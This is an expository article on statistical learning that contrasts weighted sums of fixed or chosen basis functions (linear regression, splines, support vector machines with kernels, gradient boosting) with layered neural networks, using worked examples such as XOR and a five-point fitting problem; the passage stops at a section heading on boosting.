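# Composing Activations or Adding Basis Functions: Why Deep Networks and Statistical Models Are Built Differently, and What Each Gives Up

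## Two ways to build a function from simple pieces

Supervised learning is the task of predicting an output y from an input x, using examples for which both are known. The input may be a single number, such as the floor area of a house, or a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The output may be a quantity, such as a price, or a category, such as the digit in the photograph. Linear regression and deep neural networks both make such predictions by combining simple functions. Regression multiplies each function by a weight and adds the results, while a deep network feeds the output of one function into the next.

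Either way, someone has to say what counts as a good prediction. A loss function does this: it measures how far the predictions f(xᵢ) lie from the known outputs yᵢ, which machine learning calls labels. For quantities the usual choice is the mean squared error over n examples:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Fitting a model, or training it, means searching for a function with a small loss. Squaring the errors makes one error of 4 add as much to the loss as sixteen errors of 1. Pareschi (2026), in *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, treats squaring as a modelling choice, since absolute errors respond differently to outliers.

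A function with a small loss can still predict badly. Infinitely many curves pass exactly through any finite set of points with distinct inputs, and many of them are inaccurate between those points. The search therefore has to stay within some family of functions. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) observe in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* that this restriction moves the ambiguity into the choice of family rather than removing it. Weighted sums are one such family, and compositions are another.

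### The two forms

The sum has the form

f(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + β₂φ₂(x) + … = Σ βⱼφⱼ(x)

Each φⱼ is a basis function, a simple function of the inputs, and each βⱼ is its weight. With the basis functions 1, x and x², the sum is a parabola. Other common choices are log x, the product x₁x₂ of two inputs, and an indicator that equals 1 for ages between 30 and 40 and 0 elsewhere. The hinge (x − t)₊ is particularly useful. It is zero up to a point t, called a knot, and then rises with slope one. Adding hinges to a straight line gives a line with bends, a simple kind of spline.

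The composition has the form

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

It reads from the inside out. The matrix W₁ and the constants b₁ turn the inputs into several weighted sums. The activation function σ then bends each of these sums separately. Two common activations are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the ReLU, max(0, z). One weighted sum together with its activation makes a hidden unit, and the units side by side make a layer. Finally W₂ and b₂ take a weighted sum of what the hidden units produce. A deeper network repeats the middle step:

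f(x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, write such a chain as f⁽³⁾(f⁽²⁾(f⁽¹⁾(x))) and call its length the depth. The training examples include target outputs only for the last function, which is why the layers before it are called "hidden".

### What "linear" refers to

Statisticians call the sum a linear model even when its graph is a curve, because it is linear in the weights. At x = 3, for example, the prediction from the parabola β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² is β₀ + 3β₁ + 9β₂. The 3 and the 9 are fixed before fitting, so doubling every weight doubles the prediction. Only the choice of basis functions limits how the curve can bend.

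Changing a weight inside a hidden unit does not always change the output at a constant rate. For example, at x = 1, raising w from 0 to 1 leaves ReLU(wx − 1) at 0, but raising it from 1 to 2 increases the output to 1. This affects how the model can be fitted. As Hastie and colleagues explain, least squares has a simple closed-form solution as long as the basis functions contain no hidden parameters. Otherwise, the solution requires iterative methods or numerical optimisation.

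The activation function is also what makes it worthwhile to stack layers at all. Without it, two layers merge into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

With single numbers, 2x + 1 followed by 3z + 4 gives 3(2x + 1) + 4 = 6x + 7, which is another straight line, and so would a hundred such layers. *Neural Networks*, a course lesson from the engineering school ESIEE Paris, classes this as a failure of capacity rather than optimisation, because the family does not contain the function one wants and longer training cannot help. A ReLU between the layers prevents them from combining into a single linear function. Wherever the same hidden units are positive, the network is still a linear function of its inputs, but the slopes change each time a unit switches on or off. The network is therefore piecewise linear, like the line with hinges.

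### A worked case: exclusive or

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Goodfellow and colleagues first fit it with the inputs alone, as β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. Least squares sets both slopes to 0 and the intercept to 0.5, so the prediction is 0.5 at all four points. The slopes are 0 because the output averages 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of x₂, so neither input on its own helps predict the output. No other weights would give an exact fit, because every function of this form satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), and for XOR the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

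What the model lacks is a way for x₁ to change the effect of x₂. Raising x₂ should raise the output when x₁ is 0 and lower it when x₁ is 1. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the standard remedy is to add the product x₁x₂ as a further basis function. The fit is then exact:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

A network gets there without a product. Goodfellow and colleagues use two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and give them the output weights 1 and −2:

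f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Fit in x₁ and x₂ alone | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer sends (0,1) and (1,0) to the same pair of values, h = (1,0), and a plain weighted sum can then produce the required output. Goodfellow and colleagues set these weights by hand and note that training would usually end at less tidy numbers.

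The two exact solutions are different functions. Halfway between the corners, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the formula with the product gives 0.5 and the network gives 1. The four examples don't determine which value is right, so the answer there depends entirely on the chosen family. The bend also comes from a different source in each, since a person who suspected an interaction had to supply the product in the regression, while in a trained network the person chooses the number of units and the activation, and the fitting procedure sets the rest.

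### Networks add, and statistical models compose

Freezing the inner weights of the XOR network at the values above leaves a sum of two fixed basis functions, h₁ and h₂, with weights 1 and −2. So the popular contrast between adding functions in statistics and composing them in deep learning is only roughly right.

Every network of this kind ends in a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the output layer as "still just a linear regression model", applied to h instead of x. This description holds at any depth. *A Framework for Nonstationary Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Parameters* (2025) treats the final layer as a linear combination of learned basis functions, followed by a link function that maps the result to the required range. If the network has several outputs, they share the basis functions and differ only in their weights.

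For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, the resemblance is closer still. Written out unit by unit, and leaving out the final constant, it is

f(x) = Σ βₘσ(αₘ·x + bₘ)

This is the same sum, but each basis function now has adjustable parameters αₘ and bₘ inside it. Hastie and colleagues call it an adaptive basis function method. With one input, a ReLU unit of slope one is the hinge (x − t)₊, and training can move its knot t.

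Composition is common in statistics. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, computes a weighted sum and passes it through a sigmoid to get a probability. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes linear, logistic and softmax regression (the version for several categories) in the same way, as a linear combination of basis functions followed by a map to the output. Decision trees also use composition. A tree for XOR tests x₁ first, then tests x₂ within each branch, and the two branches give opposite answers for the same value of x₂. The finished tree is also a sum with one term per leaf, where each term is a constant times an indicator that equals 1 for the inputs that reach that leaf.

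Even a polynomial can be written in nested form. Horner's rule, a method for evaluating polynomials with few multiplications, rewrites 1 + 2x + 3x² as 1 + x(2 + 3x), so that each step uses the previous step's result. Pareschi uses this chain to introduce neural networks but does not equate the two, because the steps in Horner's rule are algebra and contain no activation function.

Some models also combine the two forms by design. In *Hybrid deep additive neural networks*, Kim and Jeon (2024) replace the weighted inputs inside each hidden unit with small basis expansions, for instance in powers or cosines. They start from a sum of functions of sums, Σₖ fₖ(Σⱼ fⱼₖ(xⱼ)). If there is only one outer function and it returns its input unchanged, this reduces to the additive model used in statistics, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

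Nesting alone does not make a model hard to fit. Logistic regression nests one function inside another, yet its usual error function is convex, as Alpaydin (2025) notes in *Half-Layered Neural Networks*, so every local minimum is a global one. That guarantee no longer holds once the nonlinear basis functions contain adjustable parameters.

### A scale from fixed to learned features

Pareschi describes the difference using a table V of basis function values, with a row for each example and a column for each function. The predictions are Vβ, where β is the vector of coefficients. In polynomial regression, the columns are fixed before the labels are used, and fitting only chooses β. In a network, the table is V(θ), where θ stands for all the inner parameters. Fitting chooses θ and β together, so the columns themselves change. If θ is held fixed, the problem is linear regression again. Earlier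 models of this type include splines with movable knots and radial basis functions, which are bumps with adjustable centres and widths. Hastie and colleagues warn that freeing such parameters turns a straightforward linear problem into a "combinatorially hard nonlinear" one.

Between wholly fixed and wholly learned columns lie several intermediate cases.

| Method | Set without the labels | Fitted to the labels |
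|---|---|---|
| Polynomial or spline regression | every basis function | the weights |
| Support vector machine | the kernel, a similarity function that stands for a fixed set of features | the weights |
| Network with a random hidden layer | all inner weights, drawn at random | the output weights |
| Half-layer network | a random direction for each unit | a scale and a shift for each unit, and the output weights |
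| Boosted trees | the size of each tree | each tree's splits and values, once, when it joins the sum |
| Network with one hidden layer | width and activation | all inner and output weights together |
| Deep network | depth, widths and activation | the weights of all layers together |

In practice, the labels have some influence on the features even for the methods at the top of the table, because analysts often try several polynomial degrees or kernels and keep whichever predicts best. Boosting sits in the middle because it uses the labels to fit each new tree and then leaves that tree unchanged. In a deep network, all the layers keep changing during training, and a change to the first layer changes the input to every later one.

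Oran Looney's essay *Adaptive Basis Functions* illustrates what moving down the table can achieve. Looney approximated a wiggly curve between 0 and 1 with several kinds of sum and added up the squared errors over 101 points. Twenty fixed step functions left a total of 0.11, and 21 sine, cosine and constant terms left 0.16. Seven sigmoids with adjustable positions and widths, 21 parameters in all, left 0.0001. The comparison somewhat favors the sigmoids. The sine and cosine terms stopped at sin 10x and cos 10x, while the curve contains sin 13x and cos 23x, so a better-informed choice of fixed functions would have come closer. The curve also had no noise, and Looney measured the error on the points used for fitting, so the comparison tests how well each sum can fit a curve with few parameters, not how well it predicts new data. The sigmoid result was also the best of ten fits from random starts.

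Alpaydin compared fully trained networks with networks of half units on two sets of small greyscale images, measuring accuracy on new images. The fully trained networks had 16 hidden units and 12,730 trained weights. The others had 1,024 half units and 12,298 trained weights; each half unit had a random direction, and only its scale and shift were trained. The half units did better on handwritten digits, with 95.2% accuracy against 94.4%, and slightly worse on pictures of clothing, with 85.3% against 85.9%. A linear model on the raw pixels scored 92.3% and 84.6%. Random features with a little adjustment were therefore about as accurate as learned ones here, though they needed 64 times as many units and some 800,000 stored random numbers. But the half units lowered accuracy when Alpaydin placed them after convolutional layers, which apply small trained filters across the image. On clothing,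 accuracy was 90.3% with those layers connected directly to the output and 85.8% with 1,024 half units in between.

### Five points to fit

Images are too large to follow by hand. A much smaller data set is enough to show how each method arrives at its function:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The points stay at zero up to x = 2 and then climb by one at each step. No straight line passes through all five, but the hinge (x − 2)₊ does. A regression on fixed hinges can reproduce that formula only if someone has already placed a knot at 2, while a method that adjusts its basis functions has to learn the knot's location from the labels.

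## Fitting a sum of fixed basis functions: regression, splines and support vector machines

Someone who doesn't know where the five points bend might spread two knots evenly over the range, at x = 1 and x = 3. The basis is then 1, x, (x − 1)₊ and (x − 3)₊. The online chapter *Splines and Penalized Regression* shows that weighted sums of such functions produce every continuous piecewise linear function that bends only at the knots. With q knots, the basis has q + 2 functions.

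Evaluating each function at each example gives the table V, shown here with the labels beside it:

| 1 | x | (x − 1)₊ | (x − 3)₊ | Label y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Fitting uses only these numbers, so it works the same way for hinges, cosines or powers. *Splines and Generalized Additive Models*, a set of lecture notes from the French engineering university UTC, calls this the beauty of the approach.

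### Solving for the weights

The residual rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the part of a label that the prediction misses. The derivative of the prediction for example i with respect to βⱼ is φⱼ(xᵢ), which is an entry of V. The derivative of the total squared error with respect to βⱼ is therefore −2 Σ rᵢφⱼ(xᵢ), or −2 times the dot product of column j of V with the residuals. Each βⱼ affects the prediction directly, whereas a weight in an early layer of a network affects it only through the later layers, so the derivative with respect to that weight contains a factor for each of those layers.

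At the minimum every derivative is zero. That gives one linear equation for each weight, and statisticians call the whole set the normal equations:

VᵀVβ = Vᵀy

For the five points they are

5β₀ + 10β₁ + 6β₂ + β₃ = 3

10β₀ + 30β₁ + 20β₂ + 4β₃ = 11

6β₀ + 20β₁ + 14β₂ + 3β₃ = 8

β₀ + 4β₁ + 3β₂ + β₃ = 2

The solution is β₀ = 0, β₁ = −1/6 and β₂ = β₃ = 2/3, so the fitted function is

f(x) = −x/6 + (2/3)(x − 1)₊ + (2/3)(x − 3)₊

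It predicts 0, −1/6, 1/3, 5/6 and 2. The three middle predictions are wrong, and the squared residuals add up to 1/36 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 1/6. With noisy labels, we could also use the matrix VᵀV to compute the standard errors of the weights.

With squared error, any point where all the derivatives are zero is a global minimum. Moving the weights in a direction v changes the predictions by Vv, and along that direction the loss is a parabola with curvature 2‖Vv‖², where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A squared length is never negative, so the loss is convex, shaped like a bowl or a trough. This is true however curved the basis functions are, because they enter the problem only as numbers in V.

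The minimum is unique when the bowl has no flat direction, meaning that Vv = 0 only for v = 0. If we delete the point at x = 4, the column for (x − 3)₊ is all zeros, so its weight can take any value without changing the loss. The minimum is also not unique when one column is a linear combination of the others, or when there are more basis functions than examples. All the best-fitting weights still give the same predictions at the training points, but they can give different predictions elsewhere.

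Columns that are nearly combinations of each other also cause problems. HSF Training's *Universal approximators*, a lesson written for physicists, fits polynomials to 1,000 noisy points with a single call to a linear algebra library, which returns the best coefficients without a starting guess or a search. With more terms, the call produced a warning that the problem was poorly conditioned. High powers of x are so similar between 0 and 1 that small rounding errors can change their coefficients greatly. The fitted polynomial also took extreme values just beyond the range of the data.

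For splines, a different basis for the same family of curves can avoid the first of these problems. The online text *Splines and generalized additive models* recommends B-splines, which are bump-shaped functions that are each non-zero over only a few neighbouring knots. Most entries of V are then zero, and the rest lie in a narrow band, so a computer can solve the equations quickly even with thousands of knots.

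### A knot in the wrong place

The residual of 1/6 comes from the fixed knots, not the solver. Every function in the chosen family is a straight line between x = 1 and x = 3, where the labels are 0, 0 and 1. The best straight-line fit to those three points leaves a residual of 1/6, so no choice of weights can do better. Changing a weight changes a hinge's slope but not where it bends. Moving either knot to 2 gives an exact fit, with weight 1 on (x − 2)₊ and 0 on everything else.

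Extra weights do not make up for a poor basis either. This spline has four weights and a parabola has three, but the parabola's squared residuals add up to 2/35, about a third of the spline's total.

One solution is to use every candidate knot. With knots at 1, 2 and 3, least squares locates the bend by giving the hinge at 2 a weight of 1 and every other function a weight of 0. But a weighted sum of the five basis functions can fit any five labels exactly, so if the labels contained measurement error, the curve would reproduce that too.

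### Penalties and how to choose them

Analysts therefore add a penalty to the squared error. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, usually leaving out the constant:

Σ rᵢ² + λ Σ βⱼ²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If (x − 2)₊ is the only basis function, its fitted weight on the five points is 5/(5 + λ), which falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 1/2 at λ = 5. The penalty keeps the problem convex. When λ is positive and the penalty covers every weight, the solution is also unique, because adding λ to each diagonal entry of VᵀV makes the objective curve upward in every direction.

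For a spline, it makes more sense to penalise the bends but not the overall level and slope. With knots at 1, 2 and 3, that means penalising only the weights of the three hinges. At λ = 1 those weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, so one sharp bend becomes three gentle ones. As λ grows, the fit approaches a straight line.

| x | y | Straight line | Parabola | Knots at 1 and 3 | Knots at 1, 2 and 3, λ = 1 |
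|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.60 | 2.03 | 2 | 1.83 |
| Sum of squared residuals | | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The penalised fit happens to have the same residual sum as the spline with misplaced knots. On noise-free points like these, the penalty only makes the fit worse. It helps when some of the variation in the labels is noise. Training error is always lowest at λ = 0, so it cannot be used to tell whether the labels are noisy.

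Cross-validation is a way to choose the penalty weight λ by measuring error on examples not used in the fit. The analyst splits the data into, for example, ten groups, fits the model ten times with a different group left out each time, and measures the error on the omitted group. The analyst repeats this for a range of values of λ, keeps the value with the lowest average error, and refits the model on all the data. The same procedure can choose the number of knots or the degree of a polynomial. Repeating the fit takes little computation because each fit only requires solving another set of linear equations.

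Applied work mostly uses cubic pieces instead of straight ones. In a cubic spline, neighbouring pieces have the same height, slope and curvature at the knot where they meet, so the joins are invisible. The usual roughness penalty is λ∫f″(x)²dx, the total squared curvature scaled by λ. Among all smooth functions of one input, the one that minimises the squared error plus this penalty is a cubic spline with its knots at the training inputs. Nobody has to choose the knots, but the basis grows with the data, as it does in kernel methods.

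### From squared error to the margin

Squared error suits quantities better than categories. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the model predicts the sign of f(x). A prediction of 3 for a label of +1 has the right sign, yet it adds 4 to the squared error. The support vector machine keeps the weighted sum of fixed functions and changes the loss. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, set out the version with kernels. Their decision function is

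f(x) = β·φ(x) + b

where φ(x) lists the values of all the basis functions at x, β lists their weights and b is a constant.

If one boundary f(x) = 0 separates the two classes, many others usually do as well. Boser and colleagues pick the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples. In the space of basis function values, an example lies at a distance |f(x)|/‖β‖ from the boundary. Doubling β and b doubles f and leaves the boundary where it was, so one can choose the scale freely, and the convenient choice makes |f(x)| equal to 1 at the nearest examples. Their distance from the boundary, the margin, is then 1/‖β‖. (Some authors use the word for the full width of the gap, 2/‖β‖.) Making the margin as large as possible means making the weights as small as possible:

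minimise ½‖β‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example

For example, take one input and two points, x = 1 with label −1 and x = 3 with label +1. The solution is f(x) = x − 2. The boundary lies halfway between the points, and the margin is 1.

Real classes often overlap, and then no β and b satisfy all the constraints. Counting mistakes and minimising the count looks like the natural remedy. But Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, point out that this problem is in general NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. They penalise the size of the violations instead. In the form now standard, each example gets a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the constraint becomes yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and the objective becomes ½‖β‖² + C Σ ξᵢ. For any given β and b, the smallest permitted slack is the larger of 0 and 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ). KTH's *Lecture 10*, from the Swedish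 technical university, substitutes this value and arrives at a problem without constraints:

½‖β‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

The second term is the hinge loss. For a label of +1, predictions of 3, 0.4 and −1 have losses of 0, 0.6 and 2. The first term is the ridge penalty again, so the support vector machine differs from ridge regression mainly in its loss. Increasing C reduces violations but narrows the margin, and cross-validation can again be used to choose C. Both terms are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Boser and colleagues consider this an important advantage over algorithms whose result depends on the starting point.

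### The dual problem and the kernel trick

The same problem has a second form, in which the unknowns belong to examples instead of basis functions. To get it, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each margin constraint and another, ρᵢ ≥ 0, to each condition ξᵢ ≥ 0. Subtracting the constraints from the objective gives the Lagrangian:

½‖β‖² + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ[yᵢ(β·φ(xᵢ) + b) − 1 + ξᵢ] − Σ ρᵢξᵢ

Setting its derivatives to zero yields three conditions:

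- From β: β = Σ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ)
- From b: Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0
- From ξᵢ: αᵢ + ρᵢ = C, and therefore 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

Now put these back. The slack terms cancel because αᵢ + ρᵢ = C, and the term in b vanishes because Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. What remains is Σ αᵢ − ½‖β‖², and writing out β turns it into the dual problem:

maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

In the two-point example, the two multipliers must be equal, so the objective is 2α − ½α²(3 − 1)², or 2α − 2α². It peaks at α = 1/2, which gives the weight ½·3 − ½·1 = 1, as before.

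An example on the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin, with yᵢf(xᵢ) > 1, has a multiplier of zero, so deleting it would leave the solution unchanged. The examples with positive multipliers are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary.

The basis functions now appear only in products of the form φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). If a simple formula K(x, z) gives the value of φ(x)·φ(z), the computer never has to build φ at all. This substitution is the kernel trick, and the classifier becomes

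f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

For two inputs, Texas A&M University's *Support-Vector Machines* expands the kernel (1 + x·z)² and finds that it equals the inner product of the features

1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂

We can check this with x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1). Then x·z = 5 and the kernel is (1 + 5)² = 36. The six feature products are 1, 6, 4, 9, 4 and 12, which also add up to 36. The factors of √2 make the two sides match.

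A formula corresponds to a set of features exactly when the matrix of its values for any set of points is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which rules out negative squared lengths. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), also meets this condition. It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its feature list is infinitely long, but computing the kernel takes only one distance and one exponential.

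### XOR with a quadratic kernel

Exclusive-or is small enough to work through the whole method by hand. Veksler's *Pattern Recognition* lecture notes code both inputs as ±1 and label a point +1 when its inputs differ and −1 when they agree. For the kernel (1 + x·z)², each point paired with itself gives (1 + 2)² = 9. Two points that differ in one input give (1 + 0)² = 1, and opposite corners give (1 − 2)² = 1. The kernel matrix therefore has 9 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else.

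Setting the derivative of the dual with respect to α₁ to zero gives

1 = 9α₁ + α₂ − α₃ − α₄

where example 2 shares the label of example 1, and examples 3 and 4 have the other. The remaining equations have the same form, so all four multipliers are equal. Each satisfies 8α = 1, hence α = 1/8. (Veksler's notes give 0.25, a slip that doubles f and leaves the boundary where it is.) In the sum β = Σ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ), the contributions to every feature except √2x₁x₂ cancel. That feature gets the weight −1/√2, so with b = 0 the classifier is

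f(x) = −x₁x₂

The fitted function returns exactly +1 or −1 at each of the four points, and all four are support vectors. With inputs and outputs rewritten as 0 and 1, it is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the same formula as in the regression with an added product. This time the modeler had to choose degree two but not the product itself, because the kernel supplied x₁x₂ along with five other features. With the kernel 1 + x·z, the only features are a constant and the two inputs, and no setting of the multipliers would separate the classes.

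### Why kernels at the training points are enough

The kernel (1 + x·z)² stands for six features, and the Gaussian kernel for infinitely many. A search over infinitely many weights sounds hopeless, yet the best function has only one coefficient for each training example. For squared error this result goes back to George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba in 1971. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extend it to any loss that depends on f only through its values at the training points, plus any penalty that strictly increases with the length ‖f‖ of the weight vector. Every minimiser then has the form

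f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x)

An unpenalised constant b adds one more term and changes nothing else.

To prove this, we split the weight vector into a combination of the training feature vectors φ(xᵢ) and a remainder v at right angles to all of them. The prediction at xᵢ is the inner product of the weight vector with φ(xᵢ), so v affects neither the training predictions nor the loss. But a non-zero v lengthens the weight vector, which raises the penalty, so v must be zero at the minimum.

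With squared error and a penalty λ‖f‖², the coefficients again solve a linear system, (K + λI)α = y, where K is the matrix of kernel values between training examples. Schölkopf and colleagues note that even when the theorem applies, the problem may have several local minima unless the loss and the penalty are both convex.

When a model has more features than training examples, the data alone cannot determine all the weights. To test how much harm this does, Cortes and Vapnik trained polynomial classifiers on 7,300 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels, and counted errors on 2,000 others. The term counts below are exact or rounded totals for a full polynomial in 256 inputs. Cortes and Vapnik give rougher and mostly higher counts, up to 10¹⁶ for degree 7.

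| Degree | Terms | Support vectors per digit | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 33,153 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 148 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 186 million | 165 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 9.7 billion | 175 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 424 billion | 185 | 4.2% |
| 7 | 16 trillion | 190 | 4.3% |

Adding products of pixels reduces the error a great deal at first. After degree 3 the error neither rises nor falls much, although the number of features grows more than a millionfold. One possible explanation is the number of support vectors. When a boundary separates the training data, leaving out an example that is not a support vector cannot change the boundary, so the classifier would still get that example right. Cortes and Vapnik cite an earlier result that, for separable data, the expected error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of examples, a bound that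 does not include the number of features.

The same paper lists error rates of 6.6% for the best two-layer network and 5.1% for a five-layer network designed for digits. These figures date from 1995 and came partly from other publications, and the support vector machines benefited from images that had been centred, straightened and smoothed. The results show that fixed features with a good penalty could compete with the networks of that time, but they are not evidence about current networks.

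### How the number of terms grows

Without kernels, the basis itself becomes the obstacle as inputs multiply. A full cubic polynomial contains every product of up to three inputs, with repeats allowed. For d inputs that makes

(d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/6

terms, which is 4 for one input, 286 for 10 and 176,851 for 100. In the last case the matrix VᵀV would have 31 billion entries, and least squares would need at least 176,851 examples to determine the weights.

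Splines scale worse with the number of inputs. To let a surface bend freely in several inputs, we multiply the pieces on each axis by the pieces on every other. Ten pieces per axis make 100 products for two inputs, 1,000 for three and 10¹⁰ for ten. If each piece covers a tenth of its axis without overlap, each product covers one cell of the grid, and only the examples in that cell help set its weight. With ten inputs, a million examples could reach at most one cell in 10,000. This exponential growth is the curse of dimensionality, and a faster computer does not remove it, because most cells contain no data.

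An additive model leaves out the products, so with ten pieces for each of ten inputs it has only about 100 basis functions. But it assumes that no input changes the effect of another, so it fails on XOR. An analyst who suspects a few interactions can add those products by hand, but with 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs to consider.

### What kernels save and what they cost

Kernels make it unnecessary to compute the features explicitly. An example in KTH's lecture compares all pairs among n examples with 100 inputs each. Computing all features up to degree 4 and taking the dot product for each pair requires about 2 million × n² operations. Evaluating (1 + x·z)⁴ for each pair requires about 50 × n², the same as for degree 2, because only the final power changes.

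The factor n² remains, since the kernel matrix has a row and a column for every example. For 60,000 examples, the matrix has 3.6 billion entries and takes up about 29 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For a million examples, it takes up 8 terabytes. The number of steps needed to solve a linear system of that size directly is proportional to n³, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. The textbook chapter *Support Vector Machines* therefore advises against the method for extremely large datasets.

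Support vector machines can reduce this computation because most multipliers may be zero. Boser and colleagues divide the data into chunks, solve the problem for the first chunk, and carry its support vectors into the next round with any new examples that violate the margin. A prediction needs only one kernel evaluation per support vector. But when classes overlap heavily, many examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, and all of them are support vectors. If the basis is small, the ordinary normal equations take less computation. A regression with 50 basis functions and a million examples needs only a 50-by-50 matrix, which a computer can add up in one pass through the data.

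Using a kernel still requires choosing the features before fitting. Cortes and Vapnik describe their mapping as "chosen a priori", and the kernel fixes both the features and their relative scales. The candidate basis functions K(xᵢ, x) are all available before the labels are used, and fitting only gives them weights. The method looks as though it learns its own basis functions because the labels determine which training points become support vectors.

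Fixed features are a disadvantage when most inputs are irrelevant. Take a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and suppose that only the first of 21 inputs affects the label. Two examples agree on that input and differ by 1 on each of the other 20. They should have the same label, but the kernel value between them is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so the label of one has almost no influence on the prediction for the other. Widening the kernel to σ² = 20 raises the value to 0.61, but a difference of 1 in the relevant input then lowers the kernel only from 1 to 0.975, so the model barely responds to the one input that matters. The weights αᵢ cannot correct this, for the same reason that no weight could move the knot from 1 to 2. One can give each input its own width and tune all 21 widths to the labels, but then the features are no longer fixed and the problem is in general no longer convex.

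## Boosting: choosing basis functions one at a time

Gradient boosting keeps the weighted sum but uses the labels to choose the basis functions. It adds one function at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors of the sum. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out the method for any differentiable loss. The basis functions are usually small decision trees with a constant prediction in each leaf.

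### The algorithm

An ordinary gradient method adjusts a model's parameters, whereas Friedman adjusts the predictions themselves. With n training examples there are n predictions, F(x₁) to F(xₙ), and the derivative of the loss with respect to each one shows which way to move it. For the loss ½(y − F)², the negative derivative is y − F, the residual. These n numbers correct only the training points, so boosting fits a tree to them, and the tree supplies a correction for every other input as well. The full procedure is:

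1. Start with the constant that minimises the loss. For squared error this is the mean label.
2. At each training point, compute the negative gradient rᵢ = −∂L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ))/∂F(xᵢ).
3. Fit a small tree to the values rᵢ by least squares.
4. In each leaf, replace the tree's value with the constant that most reduces the original loss.
5. Multiply the tree by a learning rate ν, between 0 and 1, and add it to the sum.
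6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, measuring the loss after each round on validation examples kept out of the fitting. Keep the number of trees with the lowest validation loss.

Step 5 is called shrinkage and step 6 early stopping.

The algorithm finds splits by trying them and does not need the derivative of a tree. A derivative with respect to a split's position would be useless anyway, because moving the split slightly, without crossing an example, changes no training prediction. With n examples and d inputs, a tree's first split has at most d(n − 1) places to try, or 99,900 for 1,000 examples and 100 inputs.

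A different loss changes only the numbers given to the tree. For absolute error, rᵢ is +1 or −1, the sign of the residual, and step 4 puts the median residual in each leaf. An outlier whose prediction is off by 1,000 then affects the choice of split no more than an example whose prediction is off by 1. Friedman compared losses on 100 randomly generated functions of ten inputs. With normally distributed noise, the absolute-error version was on average 7.4% worse than the best method for each function. With extremely heavy-tailed noise, the absolute-error version did far better than the squared-error version, which was only about 5% better than predicting a constant.

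### Five points and one-split trees

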